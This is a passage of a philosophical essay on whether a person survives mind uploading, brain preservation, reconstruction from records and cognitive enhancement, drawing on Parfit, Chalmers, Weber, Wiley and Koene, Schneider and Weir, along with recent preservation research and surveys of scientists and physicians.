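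But Chalmers doubts that we can draw conclusions about people from ships. Whether a ship is the same one seems to him partly a question about words, or something we can settle by stipulation, while whether a person survives seems a deeper question. In Thomas Hobbes's version of the story, somebody keeps the old planks and puts them back together in the same order, so two ships have a claim to be the original. A museum and an insurance company could disagree about which one to count as the original without either being mistaken about any fact. But if someone rebuilt a living brain from Dave's discarded neurons, Dave would not think that anyone could settle by stipulation which of the two people he was going to be.

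Parfit thinks people are more like ships than this suggests, and he compares them to clubs. If two clubs with the same rules exist at once, belonging to one is really different from belonging to the other. But if a club stops meeting and some of its members start one just like it years later, there may be no further fact that settles whether it is the same club. If people are like this, the ship is a good model for Dave, but it gives him no reason to fear instant uploading. Parfit argues that a line we have to draw arbitrarily can't separate something as good as ordinary survival from something as bad as death.

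Parfit also compares two ways of replacing his brain. In the first, a surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting an exact replica of that part. In the second, the surgeon removes all hundred parts before inserting any replicas. The resulting brains are exactly alike. The only difference is that in the first case the new parts are joined to old ones for a time, and Parfit asks how that could be the difference between life and death.

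### Do gradual replacement and copying stand or fall together?

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against the popular view that gradual replacement preserves a person while scanning the brain and building a copy produces somebody else, even if both procedures work perfectly. To remove irrelevant differences, they assume that technicians use the scan to build a physical brain out of artificial neurons. This brain is identical, atom for atom, to the one that gradual replacement would have produced.

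They link the two procedures through a third, instant replacement. As in nanotransfer, artificial neurons learn to imitate the living ones, but they all take over at once when somebody flips a master switch. Gradual replacement differs from instant replacement only in speed, and scan-and-copy differs mainly in how far the new brain is from the old one. If neither speed nor distance can determine whether someone survives, a person must survive all three procedures or none.

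At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a whole brain would take about 1,000 days. At 10,000 a second it would take 100 days, and at a million a second it would take one day. If Dave survives at the slow end of this range and dies at the fast end, there are two possibilities:

- *A cut-off.* Dave survives at one speed, but if the surgeons work the slightest bit faster, he dies and somebody else wakes up.
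- *A blend.* As the speed increases, the upload is less and less Dave and more and more someone new. One upload might be 80% Dave and a faster one 30%.

Wiley and Koene think any cut-off would be arbitrary, as would the points at which a blend began and ended. They also find the blend hard to understand, because two uploads that were alike in every atom would contain different proportions of Dave. We can perhaps imagine part of a person surviving, but it is much harder to imagine 20% of a new person coming into existence.

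Wiley and Koene point out that, unlike in the puzzle about heaps, people disagree about whether the two ends of the uploading series differ at all. This is a good answer to someone who only points out that small changes can add up. It is less effective against someone who has a separate reason to think the ends differ, such as a theory that a person survives only if their brain does.

Wiley and Koene also appeal to simplicity. A connection between speed and identity would have no physical effects, and nobody could detect it, so they think we should assume there isn't one. But no experiment could show that Dave survives slow replacement either. If we gave up every untestable claim about identity, we would end up closer to Parfit's view than to the view that Dave is identical to his upload.

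They are just as doubtful that a stream of consciousness could depend on the speed of replacement when the finished brains are the same. Wiley went further in his later essay for Carboncopies, where he based identity on the memories a person has at a given moment and didn't require any experience to continue into the next. Speed would then be irrelevant. But taken literally, this view would also make Dave's history irrelevant, so a stranger who acquired the same memories by chance would be Dave.

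Wiley and Koene believe that people would survive both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy. But their argument gives a pessimist about scan-and-copy an equally good reason to refuse gradual replacement. Corabi and Schneider, who are pessimistic about both, could accept the whole argument.

### Jumping through space

Corabi and Schneider's objection to spatial jumps is strongest against instant uploading, which has no step-by-step path from the brain to the computer. Chalmers's counterexample is Yale University, which he says moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. He doesn't know exactly how it moved, but he finds it easy to imagine that it did so the moment someone issued a decree. It might even have existed in both towns for a while, or in neither.

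One could reply that people are more fundamental than universities. Chalmers points out that Corabi and Schneider mean their objection to work for materialists, who don't think people are fundamental. If people were nonphysical souls, we would have little reason to expect them to move like physical objects. But materialists don't think cats are fundamental either, and a cat can't be moved just by declaring that it has a new location.

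Wiley and Koene reply that gradual replacement involves jumps too. An artificial neuron can't be in exactly the same place as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function jumps by about 10 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They say these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres over a whole brain, so a few more metres across a room can hardly matter.

Adding up the jumps is misleading. If a thousand people in a crowd each take a one-metre step forward, the crowd has moved one metre, not a kilometre. But Wiley and Koene are right that any limit on distance would be arbitrary. They suspect that we regard microns as safe and metres as dangerous only because we can't see microns, and they ask whether aliens of a different size would set a different limit. They think minds don't have locations, so they can't be moved.

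A pessimist can agree that distance doesn't matter in itself and still be suspicious of jumps because of a worry about causes. If a billiard ball vanished and one just like it appeared across the room, we would doubt that it was the same ball, because the first ball would not seem to have kept itself in existence until the second appeared.

### How new parts become old parts

Weber bases his defence of selective optimism on causes of this kind. He notes that Olson once doubted whether anybody believed people could survive gradual but not all-at-once uploading, although Dainton's theory implies that. Weber accepts for the sake of argument that distance makes no difference, but argues that speed can.

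Speed seems to make a difference to ordinary objects. If mechanics replace a few worn parts, you get your own car back, but if they scrap every part in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, you get a new car. Weber also thinks Wiley and Koene rely too heavily on the finished brains being identical, when how a brain came about matters too. Even someone exactly like your future self would not be a candidate for being you if nothing about you had caused them to exist.

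Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters only because it affects immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones. A rock is here now because it was here a moment ago. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and we put all the dust back exactly where it had been, he thinks we would have made a replica, because too little of the new statue's existence would be due to the old one.

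When people replace an object's parts, he measures immanent causation by how much of the object's next state its old parts produce, rather than parts that have just arrived. The old parts' share need not fall to nothing by the end of a complete replacement, because new parts become old parts by taking part in the object's work for a while, and they then help to incorporate later arrivals.

Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts that contribute equally to whatever it does next. A new part takes three units of time to become an old one. After ten units of time, the position is:

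| Parts replaced per unit of time | Replaced so far | Already old | Still new | Share of the work done by old parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |

(His paper misprints 97% as "0.97%" and the other figures in the same way.) In the last row, none of the original parts remain, but parts that the object has already made its own do 70% of the work. If somebody replaces all 100 parts at once, such parts do none of it.

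Weber concludes that slow replacement involves only one piece of "mental hardware", while instant replacement and scan-and-copy involve two, one of which the surgeons destroy. If a person lasts only as long as their mental hardware lasts and supports their mental life, Dave survives the slow procedure but neither of the others. This also answers Parfit's question about the hundred operations. Joining the new parts to the old ones for a time matters because it makes them parts of the same brain.

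### How long does it take to join a brain?

The toy model has a consequence that Weber doesn't draw. Suppose the whole replacement takes a time *T*, at a steady pace, and a new part takes a time *c* to become an old one. As long as *T* is longer than *c*, the share of the work that old parts do never falls below

1 − *c*/*T*.

In the first row of Weber's example, *T* is 100 and *c* is 3, which gives 97%. So whether a replacement is slow enough depends on how long it takes compared with the time a part needs to join. Weber doesn't estimate this time for a brain. The next table gives the lowest share for three invented values.

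| Length of the whole replacement | If joining takes a hundredth of a second | If joining takes an hour | If joining takes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 months | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10 hours | Over 99.9% | 90% | 0% |
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 second | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| An instant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, an upload that takes ten hours is as bad as an instant one if joining takes a week, but Dave could safely upload in about a second if joining takes a hundredth of a second.

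Weber says only that incorporation plausibly takes some time, and it is hard to see why it should take long. People often need months to get used to a cochlear implant because its signals differ from those of a healthy ear. But Dave's artificial neurons do exactly what the old ones did, so the rest of his brain has nothing to get used to. A new spark plug is part of the engine as soon as the engine runs. Likewise, an artificial neuron may be part of Dave's brain as soon as it has received and responded to signals from its neighbours, which takes a few thousandths of a second. Weber's account would then still distinguish instant replacement from slower kinds, but it would give Dave no reason to prefer years to seconds.

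Weber's argument also depends heavily on incorporation. In Wiley and Koene's version of instant replacement, the artificial neurons have been imitating the living ones, so the state of Dave's old brain helps cause the first state of the new one. Weber has to say that this is one object affecting another, as when a seal leaves its mark in wax. That is true only if the artificial neurons aren't yet part of Dave's brain, because otherwise the causation would be immanent.

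His evidence from ordinary objects doesn't entirely support him either. Parfit imagines that the gold watch he was given as a boy once lay in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Most people would say that he got his own watch back, although for that month there was arguably no watch to keep itself in existence. This suggests that an object can sometimes last without the kind of continuity Weber requires. The example doesn't help DigiDave much, though, because the repairer put the old parts back and DigiDave's parts are all new.

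His argument also depends on the claim that people need the same mental hardware to survive. The narrow psychological theory, which Weber calls arguably the standard view, implies this, as do some biological theories. On the wide psychological theory, any reliable cause is enough, so Dave survives instant replacement however little of the work his old parts do. Weber admits he hasn't proved that instant uploading would kill people. He aims only to show that it is reasonable to accept gradual uploading and refuse the other kinds, and he succeeds. That combination follows from a theory of identity that many philosophers hold for other reasons, although Wiley and Koene called it a fallacy.

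Weber still faces Wiley and Koene's dilemma, though. As the replacement speeds up and immanent causation declines, there must be either a sharp cut-off at which Dave stops surviving or a range of cases in which it is indeterminate whether he survives. Weber agrees that neither option is attractive. But we already have to accept one or the other for cars and trees, so he thinks a theory that treats people the same way is simpler, and that Wiley and Koene would have to justify an exception.

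Chalmers's doubt about ships is one possible justification. We can easily say that a hastily rebuilt car is neither clearly the old one nor clearly a new one, because we can decide what to call it. But Dave wants to know whether he will wake up. He can avoid the borderline cases by choosing a very slow procedure, and this is a sensible precaution if nobody knows how long a neuron takes to join a brain.

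However, a brain could incorporate artificial neurons slowly even if surgeons removed the living ones all at once. Suppose each artificial neuron takes turns with its living partner for a month, each doing half the work, before the surgeons remove the living neurons. By Weber's measure, the artificial neurons would be old parts by then, and they would take over all the work. Dave would instantly lose half the parts of his brain, but people have survived the loss of a hemisphere, and his remaining half could still do everything the whole had done.

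## Uploading from a preserved brain or from records

Dave can ask for a very slow replacement only if surgeons learn to do one while he is alive. Chalmers thinks adequate uploading technology may not arrive in his own lifetime. He suggests that people in this position could still reach a future with superintelligent machines by having their brains preserved, in the hope that someone will later revive or upload them, or by leaving records from which someone could reconstruct their minds.

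### Two ways to preserve a brain

The older method uses cold to try to preserve tissue so that it could one day live again. Ice crystals destroy cells, so technicians replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants. When they cool the tissue, it sets like glass, which is called vitrification. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes how the cryonics organisation Alcor does this. Alcor's team connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it to near freezing, replaces the blood with a clear solution, and slowly adds the cryoprotectant.

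Vitrification has worked on small pieces of brain. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Hirngewebe einfrieren* describes a study in which nerve cells in vitrified mouse tissue sent electrical signals again after several days in storage. Whole brains are harder, because the cryoprotectant draws water out of them. A January 2026 preprint, whose abstract the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, found no visible ice damage in vitrified rabbit brains, but the brains had shrunk enough to obscure their fine anatomy. When the researchers washed out most of the cryoprotectant, some neurons "exploded", according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*. The researchers say they can prevent this, but the preprint doesn't include the evidence.

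The newer method is chemical fixation. Technicians pump aldehydes through the blood vessels, which bind together the proteins in each cell. They can then add cryoprotectant and store the tissue cold, so that it lasts for centuries. Fixation keeps a much clearer record of the brain's wiring than vitrification does, and probably holds most of its molecules in place too. But it stops every living process, and warming a fixed brain would not restart it. Someone would first have to undo the chemical bonds throughout the tissue, which no known technique can do. Vitrification therefore suits people who hope to have their brains revived, while fixation mainly preserves information from which someone could build an upload.

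### What customers could buy in 2026

In March 2026, Nectome was selling preservations in advance, having spent ten years developing a form of fixation. *Less Dead* (Song, 2026), the company's announcement, says technicians have to begin within twelve minutes of death, so Nectome doesn't handle emergencies. Its customers must be terminally ill, travel to a centre in Oregon, and die there with medical assistance. Technicians then fix the whole body and later store it at −32°C. The fixed body lasts for months at room temperature, which leaves time for an open-casket funeral before storage. The company hoped to gain accreditation and preserve its first people in 2026.

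Its main evidence comes from pigs. When the team worked within the time limit, electron microscopes showed intact membranes and clearly defined synapses (Future Timeline, 2026), and the researchers could trace the neurons' branches. They did not recover any brain activity or memories.

Sparks Brain Preservation charges $45,000 for fixation of the brain, including cremation of the rest of the body, or $100,000 for fixation of the brain and body (*Services*). Sparks sends technicians out when a customer dies, so it can serve people whose deaths were unplanned. This delays preservation, and Song argues that no emergency service could meet Nectome's standard.

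Nectome also asks customers how they are willing to come back. They can forbid destructive uploading, allow it only after a hundred years, or allow it only once 1,000 other people have done it and liked it. The last condition would protect a customer from faulty technology, but the uploads' satisfaction would not be evidence that the original people had survived.

### What neuroscientists and physicians expect

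Song says Nectome preserves all the information that revival would require. Neuroscientists are less sure. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, most of whom had presented work at conferences on computational neuroscience. They asked respondents to imagine a brain fixed and cooled under ideal conditions:

| What they asked | Median answer |
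|---|---|
| Would the brain keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory make an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, with activity recordings only from other members of its species? | 40% |
| Could they do so with recordings from that animal's own brain cells? | 62% |

Answers to the first question clustered around 10% and 75%, so few of these neuroscientists put the chance near the median of 41%. They also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them. About 70% thought that long-term memories consist mainly of which neurons connect and how strongly, but they disagreed about how much molecular detail someone would need to read a memory. Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of a smaller group of memory specialists responded, so the results may not represent the field.

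Respondents' median estimate for when someone would have emulated a human brain was 2125, far later than Schons's optimistic estimate of the late 2040s. If they are right, a person preserved today would spend about a century in storage, and the organisation storing them would have to last that long.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) put a similar question to 334 US physicians in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. In their scenario, technicians preserve an elderly patient within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies show that the brain is intact down to the synapses and key molecules. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible. When asked how plausible future revival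 was, 28% called it plausible and 47% implausible.

The paper compares the 25.5% with the 22% of patients who reach hospital alive after resuscitation elsewhere, but grants that the uncertainty is of a different kind. The difference is large, because the 22% is a count of people who lived, while the 25.5% is a guess about something that has never happened. The physicians also had no special knowledge of how brains store memories, and the invitation told them the subject, which may have attracted people who were already interested. The authors are not neutral either, since one works for the European Biostasis Foundation and another has written a book on why we should abolish death.

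Neither survey estimates a patient's chance of survival. Both assume excellent preservation, which many real patients won't get. Even if the information is preserved, the patient survives only if someone wants to use it, the upload is conscious, and the upload is the same person as the patient.

### Memories that outlast their synapses

A study of mice offers more direct evidence about what a preserved brain must keep. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), published in *Science*, Lin and colleagues put mice into artificial hibernation, then tested them on a spatial task and on whether they could still tell a setting they had learned to fear from a neutral one. The mice remembered what they had learned, even though neurons in the hippocampus fired about 70% less often during hibernation and more than half of the synapses there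 disappeared, according to the University of Tsukuba.

GEN's *long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation* reports that large and small synapses were equally likely to disappear, although neuroscientists had long thought that memories last because some synapses grow larger and stronger. The synapses that tended to last were those where a single swelling on the sending neuron contacts several receiving points. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* that neurons involved in a new memory expand their connections through such swellings. The arrangement of these synapses may therefore matter more than their size, though the hibernation study shows only that their arrangement is associated with memory.

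If mice can lose half the synapses in a region without forgetting, a preserved brain may not have to be perfect. But hibernation spared a particular group of synapses. There is no reason to expect a brain that decays for hours after death to lose only the dispensable ones, and losing a random half could do much more damage.

The mice also had living brains that could repair themselves before the tests. The neuroscientists' survey mentions an earlier finding that the small bumps on neurons where synapses form can vanish in the cold and reappear in the same places when the tissue warms up, so something else in the tissue must record where they belong. If technicians chemically fixed a brain while those bumps were missing, a map of its synapses would be incomplete, and an upload based on it would lack connections that a living brain would have regrown. Preserving the molecules too would help,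 but only if somebody knew which ones mattered.

### Waking up or being copied

Suppose Dave's brain survives in storage with everything needed to revive it. Chalmers says that reviving it would be like waking someone from a long coma, so it is natural to think that Dave himself would wake up. Anyone who thinks people survive destructive uploading can also be optimistic about creating an upload from the stored brain without ever reviving it. But those who think destructive uploading kills people have the same reason to object here, and the years in storage don't remove that reason.

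Preserving a brain is more like some heart operations than like a coma, because a comatose brain is still alive and active. In these operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain shows no electrical activity, then stop the circulation. Patients routinely recover fully after half an hour in this state, and hardly anyone thinks that they died and someone else woke up. If half an hour without electrical activity in the brain doesn't end a person's life, it's hard to see why a century would, provided the same brain starts working again.

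That condition is easier to meet with vitrification than with fixation. If future doctors warmed Dave's vitrified brain and repaired some damaged cells, most people would say it was his old brain. In a fixed brain, they would have to free and repair nearly every protein, and might have to replace many of them. The result might be more like Weber's crumbled statue, rebuilt from its own dust, than like a patient who had woken up. So someone who thinks survival depends on the living brain has a reason to prefer vitrification, while someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough has a reason to prefer fixation, because it currently keeps a better record.

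Nobody can revive a brain preserved by either method. *Physician estimates* says organisations have preserved several hundred people and revived none. According to *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, doctors would have to repair damage from lack of oxygen, toxic cryoprotectants and temperature changes, then cure whatever killed the patient. Because people die of different causes, each patient would need a separate plan.

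If doctors could do all this, Chalmers suggests that they might then upload Dave gradually. That would avoid the doubts about destructive uploading and leave only the smaller doubts about gradual uploading, because Dave would again have a working brain, whose old parts could work with the new ones, and a stream of consciousness that the replacement need not interrupt. But if surgeons replaced his brain one neuron at a time while it was still in storage, they would only be building a copy slowly, since no old part would ever work with a new one and Dave would have no experiences to continue.

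Chalmers also imagines technicians making a series of uploads from Dave's preserved brain as scanners improve, then reviving the brain itself. An optimist could call this fission and say that Dave survives as all of them. A pessimist would say that only the revived man is Dave. The scans would have to leave the brain intact, which no present method of tracing a brain's wiring does.

Chalmers points out that these questions matter today because customers have to leave instructions. A preserved person who is destructively uploaded risks only the chance of revival, while a healthy person risks the rest of their life. If the chance of revival is tiny, even someone who doubts that uploading is survival may reasonably agree to be uploaded. Someone who is unsure could ask the company to try revival first and upload them only if revival proves impossible or the company is about to fail.

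### Reconstructing Einstein

Most people will not have their brains preserved. Chalmers considers reconstructive uploading for them, in which a superintelligent AI could build an upload from any surviving records, including genes and other people's memories. He asks whether a functional isomorph of Einstein built this way would be Einstein. An optimist would say it was as if Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived.

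Chalmers says that even limited records might reveal a lot, because all human brains are built in much the same way. But there is still a great deal to work out. Schons estimates that each neuron has 3,000 to 6,000 synapses, so a brain with 86 billion neurons has at least 258 trillion connections. A list of only their destinations would take up more than a million gigabytes, while a person who spoke 16,000 words a day for 80 years would produce less than three gigabytes of text.

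The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the wiring is common to everyone and some of it may not matter, as with the mice. Video would also add far more data to the records. The deeper problem is that different minds could have left the same records. Suppose Einstein had a frightening dream as a boy, never told anyone, and left no trace of it in his writing. An AI could give its Einstein no memory of the dream, or make up a plausible one, and nobody could tell from the records that it was wrong. A functional isomorph has to match the original in what he kept to himself and in how he would have reacted to things that never happened to him, so an AI that recovered only what the records settled would produce someone who merely resembled Einstein.

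Chalmers treats reconstruction from detailed brain scans as ordinary uploading with a delay, and thinks much the same options apply to other records. The theories of identity divide in a similar way, but the quality of the evidence matters more here. In the table, Dave has died, and the question is whether he survives.

| Theory | Doctors revive his brain | Technicians upload his preserved brain | An AI reconstructs him from records |
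|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, wide | Yes | Yes | Only if the records preserve enough of his mind |
| Psychological, narrow | Yes | No | No |
| Biological, brain version | Yes, if it is still the same brain | No | No |
| Biological, organism version | Yes, if they revive his body too | No | No |
| Closest continuer | Yes | Yes, if nobody revives the brain | Yes, if the result is close enough and nothing is closer |
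| Further fact | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

(On the organism version, Dave would have reason to pay Sparks the extra $55,000 to keep his body.)

On the wide psychological theory, Einstein's letters can be a reliable cause of the upload's beliefs, since he would have written different letters if he had believed different things. But if the AI invented a memory of the childhood dream and guessed correctly, the memory would match the original only by luck, which satisfies the widest version of the theory but not the wide one. For Einstein and the upload to be strongly connected in Parfit's sense, the AI would have to recover half the usual day-to-day links without relying on luck, and most of those links concern things nobody writes down.

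Under the closest-continuer theory, if two companies reconstructed Einstein from records and filled the gaps differently, the more accurate reconstruction might be Einstein and the other someone else, but nobody could find out which was which.

### Copying a person's answers

Language models can already imitate particular people to some extent. In 2024 a team led by Joon Sung Park at Stanford University interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The team then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were.

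Much of this accuracy came from information about what kind of person was answering. Given only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views, the model still scored 71% on the same scale, and the two-hour interview added 14 points. The researchers also tried personality tests and economic games, but did not test whether the model could correctly answer questions about parts of a person's past that the person hadn't mentioned.

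Even a perfect score would not make the model a functional isomorph, because the model could give the same answers as the person without reaching them in the same way. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. Nothing in the model corresponds to any particular neuron of the person it imitates, and the same model imitated all 1,052 people, with only the transcript changing. Chalmers's proposal needs an AI that could use a person's answers to work out the brain that produced them, which is much harder than predicting the next answer.

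Chalmers points out that even if such an AI existed, our successors might not want to reconstruct everyone who ever lived. A person could leave a bank account that gathers interest to pay them for the work, but money may mean nothing to them. His own strategy is to write about uploading, in the hope that they will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong". His writing would also give them better records than most people leave, though mainly of his opinions.

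## Making an upload superintelligent, and whether the same person remains

A perfect upload of Dave would be no smarter than Dave, so he would also have to enhance himself to live as the equal of superintelligent machines. Enhancement could change him far more than the uploading did, because it deliberately alters the mind that good uploading preserves. So even if the upload is conscious and is Dave, he might not survive the enhancement.

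### Speed, memory and design

The simplest enhancement is to run the same mind on faster hardware. At a thousand times normal speed, Dave would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. The speedup itself would not change his thoughts or their order, or remove any of his memories or habits, so on a psychological theory of survival, speed alone does not threaten his survival. But no human memory has ever had to hold a thousand years of experience, and by the end of the year he might have forgotten his parents, even though nobody had changed anything except his speed.

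Dave could also add memory and senses. Schneider's *Future Minds* (2008) gives the examples of a chip that expands a law student's working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, and of echolocation, which bats use to navigate. She asks whether such additions would break too sharply with the earlier mind. If survival depends on what a person keeps, it is hard to see why they would. Dave would still remember his childhood after gaining echolocation, and nobody thinks that people become someone else when they learn to read or receive a cochlear implant.

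Some enhancements delete habits or memories. Schneider's examples range from removing bad chess habits to erasing memories of an unhappy relationship or a whole childhood. She thinks that on a psychological theory, losing your childhood memories would clearly mean losing something essential to you. This seems too strict, since a man who woke up without memories of his first ten years would still have nearly everything else, although a series of such deletions could leave very little.

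Extra memory might even strengthen Dave's connection to his past. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, note that phones and diaries already help people recover memories they would otherwise lose, and that someone with Alzheimer's disease might use such a device to preserve psychological continuity. An upload that never forgot anything would be more closely tied to its earlier life than any human is. Turner and Schneider are less sure about narrative theories, such as Marya Schechtman's, on which a person also needs an integrated story of their life. If a device selected Dave's memories and arranged them into a story, he might stop doing this himself.

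Replacing the mind's architecture, meaning its basic parts and how they work together, is the greatest threat to remaining the same person. Suppose engineers replaced Dave's attention, which can follow only a few things at once, with a system that pursued ten thousand lines of thought and compared the results. Some of his character may depend on his old limits. He is patient because difficult things take him a long time, and he asks his friends for advice because he doubts his own judgement. He would no longer need either trait, so both could disappear without the engineers deleting them.

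Schneider says that many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, believe that a person is essentially a pattern of computation, which includes the brain's systems for perception, attention and general reasoning as well as its memories. On a strict reading of this view, Dave would survive a move to a computer, because the pattern stays the same, but he wouldn't survive having his attention system replaced. A biological theorist, by contrast, might accept an implant that made a living brain cleverer but refuse to upload. Integration requires both uploading and enhancement, so Dave needs a theory on which he survives both.

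### One component at a time

Chalmers asks whether someone would survive being enhanced until they had a completely different cognitive architecture. He thinks the answer is clearest if the change is gradual. If his own mind were overhauled one component at a time, with "reasonable psychological continuity" from each stage to the next, he thinks it would be reasonable to say he had survived.

This resembles Chalmers's argument for gradual uploading, but there each new circuit did exactly what the old tissue had done. Weir's objection to the uploading argument is that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers can answer that Lego bricks don't do what neurons do. He can't defend enhancement that way, because its new components don't do what the old ones did either. His case for surviving enhancement therefore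 depends entirely on psychological continuity.

Suppose each stage of Dave's enhancement keeps 95% of the memories, values and habits he had at the stage before. If the losses are independent, anything he still has from the beginning runs the same 5% risk each time, and the expected share of the original that remains after *n* stages is 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this with slower rates of loss.

| Kept at each stage | Left after 14 stages | Left after 50 stages | Left after 100 stages |
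|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 87% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If each stage preserves 95% of the previous Dave, the new Dave remembers nearly everything that happened to his predecessor, loves the same people and carries on with the same plans. But after 100 stages, less than 1% of the first Dave remains.

Smaller steps wouldn't help if the total change stayed the same. If the engineers split every stage in two, there would be 200 stages and still only 0.6% of Dave's original memories, values and habits left. Protecting particular ones would help. If the engineers made sure that 30% never changed, at least that 30% would remain at the end. But someone would have to choose what to protect, and some of it might depend on the parts the engineers wanted to replace.

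### Continuity without much connection

Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity explains why this example is troubling. If 100% in the table stands for the usual number of direct links from one day to the next, then by stage 14 Dave has less than half that number with his original self, and Parfit required at least half for strong connectedness. But even at stage 100, overlapping chains of strong connectedness still make him continuous with his original self.

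A psychological theory of identity has to accept that such chains preserve the person, or a woman of sixty might not be the person she was at twenty. But if a chain is enough to make her the same person, then a superintelligence connected to Dave by such a chain is also Dave.

If identity is continuity without rivals, Chalmers is right that the person survives. But Parfit thought that identity was not what mattered and that connectedness was more important than continuity. Weir reports that he also thought the concern we can reasonably have for a future person diminishes as our connections to that person weaken. On this view, Dave could correctly believe that the superintelligence would be him and still have little reason to look forward to being it.

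David Lewis, who also thought survival consisted in these relations, imagined Methuselah's memories and character slowly fading and being replaced over his 969 years. Lewis preferred to say that several overlapping people had lived in that life. If two stages of one person could be at most 137 years apart, then each 137-year stretch was a person, though he admitted that any such limit was more or less arbitrary. By this method, the superintelligence is not the Dave who chose enhancement, although each shares stages with people in between.

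Chalmers could reply that something similar happens to everyone. A woman of forty remembers almost nothing from before she was three. She doesn't share the three-year-old's beliefs, fears or ambitions, and she has kept few of her habits. Yet we think she is the same person, that growing up was good for her, and that refusing to grow up, if she could have, would have been a terrible mistake.

The comparison shows that losing most direct connections need not be a disaster. But the girl kept the same living brain and body, so biological theorists can explain why she survived. Dave has already given up his, so only the psychological chain links him to the superintelligence. The girl also had few settled plans or long friendships to lose. An adult who woke up with a better mind but no interest in his children would have lost something that no three-year-old has. Dave's change would also be much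 greater than the girl's if a superintelligence is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. It is far from obvious that gradually enhancing a mouse until it could write novels would be good for the mouse.

### Schneider's warning

Schneider warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, that "each human who enhances may, unbeknownst to them, end their life in the process." Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. Its Human Calculator product would give customers extraordinary mathematical ability, and its Zen Garden would give them the meditative states of a Zen master. A bundle called Merge would enhance all of a customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud over five years.

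Turner and Schneider say that before buying anything, customers should find out which of their own properties are essential, meaning the ones they could not exist without. Knowingly giving up an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide", however intelligent the resulting mind was. On a biological theory, Merge is fatal because it replaces the brain. On a psychological theory, it might still be fatal if it changed memories or personality so radically that it broke psychological continuity.

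"Suicide" is a strong word for this. Someone who bought Merge because they reasonably expected to survive, and turned out to be wrong, would have died by accident. The word fits the worked example even less well, because no stage breaks the continuity and there is no particular day on which Dave dies. But Schneider is right that gradual change doesn't remove the danger. In the talk *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider describes someone who buys a memory chip, years later an internet connection, and then one enhancement after another, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" The person may never face a decision that seems important enough to think over.

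Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility", because philosophers have disagreed about personal identity for centuries and no experiment could settle it. Regulators should make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the disagreement, as drug companies have to disclose medical risks. Customers might also see a counsellor first, as many American patients do before genetic tests. Counselling would be useful even if the counsellor couldn't say who was right. A customer who learned that a product would probably change their feelings about their family could refuse it for that reason, whatever they thought about identity.

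Schneider told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she would gladly enhance herself if she knew she would still be herself. To be safe, she would choose biological enhancements that didn't radically change her abilities in a short time. This would protect her living brain, but on a psychological theory of personal identity, slow enhancements could still eventually leave very little of her original mind.

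### Wanting to be superintelligent and thinking it possible

Weir's dilemma is that people's reason for wanting to become superhuman assumes identity is deep, while their reason for thinking they can assumes it isn't. The dilemma applies even if one theory allows both uploading and enhancement. Weir considers three ways out and concludes that all of them favour modest enhancement.

Someone could accept that identity is only a kind of continuity and insist that it matters anyway. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines a person who loves cubes but cares nothing for solids with six square faces. When he learns that cubes are such solids, he should start valuing the solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns it is only violet quartz, she can reasonably value it less.

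Sosa's comparison seems closer to how people feel about their own lives. Many people stop believing in souls without becoming less afraid of death, so their wish to live can't have depended on that belief the way the amethyst's value depended on magic. But this is a better reason to care about ordinary survival than about continuing through radical enhancement. Even if continuity is worth as much as we thought survival was, Dave can still ask why he should care about a mind that has almost none of his memories or values.

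Believing in a further fact would solve that problem. If Dave is a soul, or something like one, he could in principle survive any change, and he might be fully present in a mind that had nothing else in common with him. But he couldn't find out whether he had survived. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will tell us which procedures preserve identity. Weir replies that more computing power won't help, because we lack evidence about where souls go. He adds that transhumanists have only technology to rely on, whereas religious believers can trust God to bring them safely to the next world. So Dave's best precaution would be to change as little as possible.

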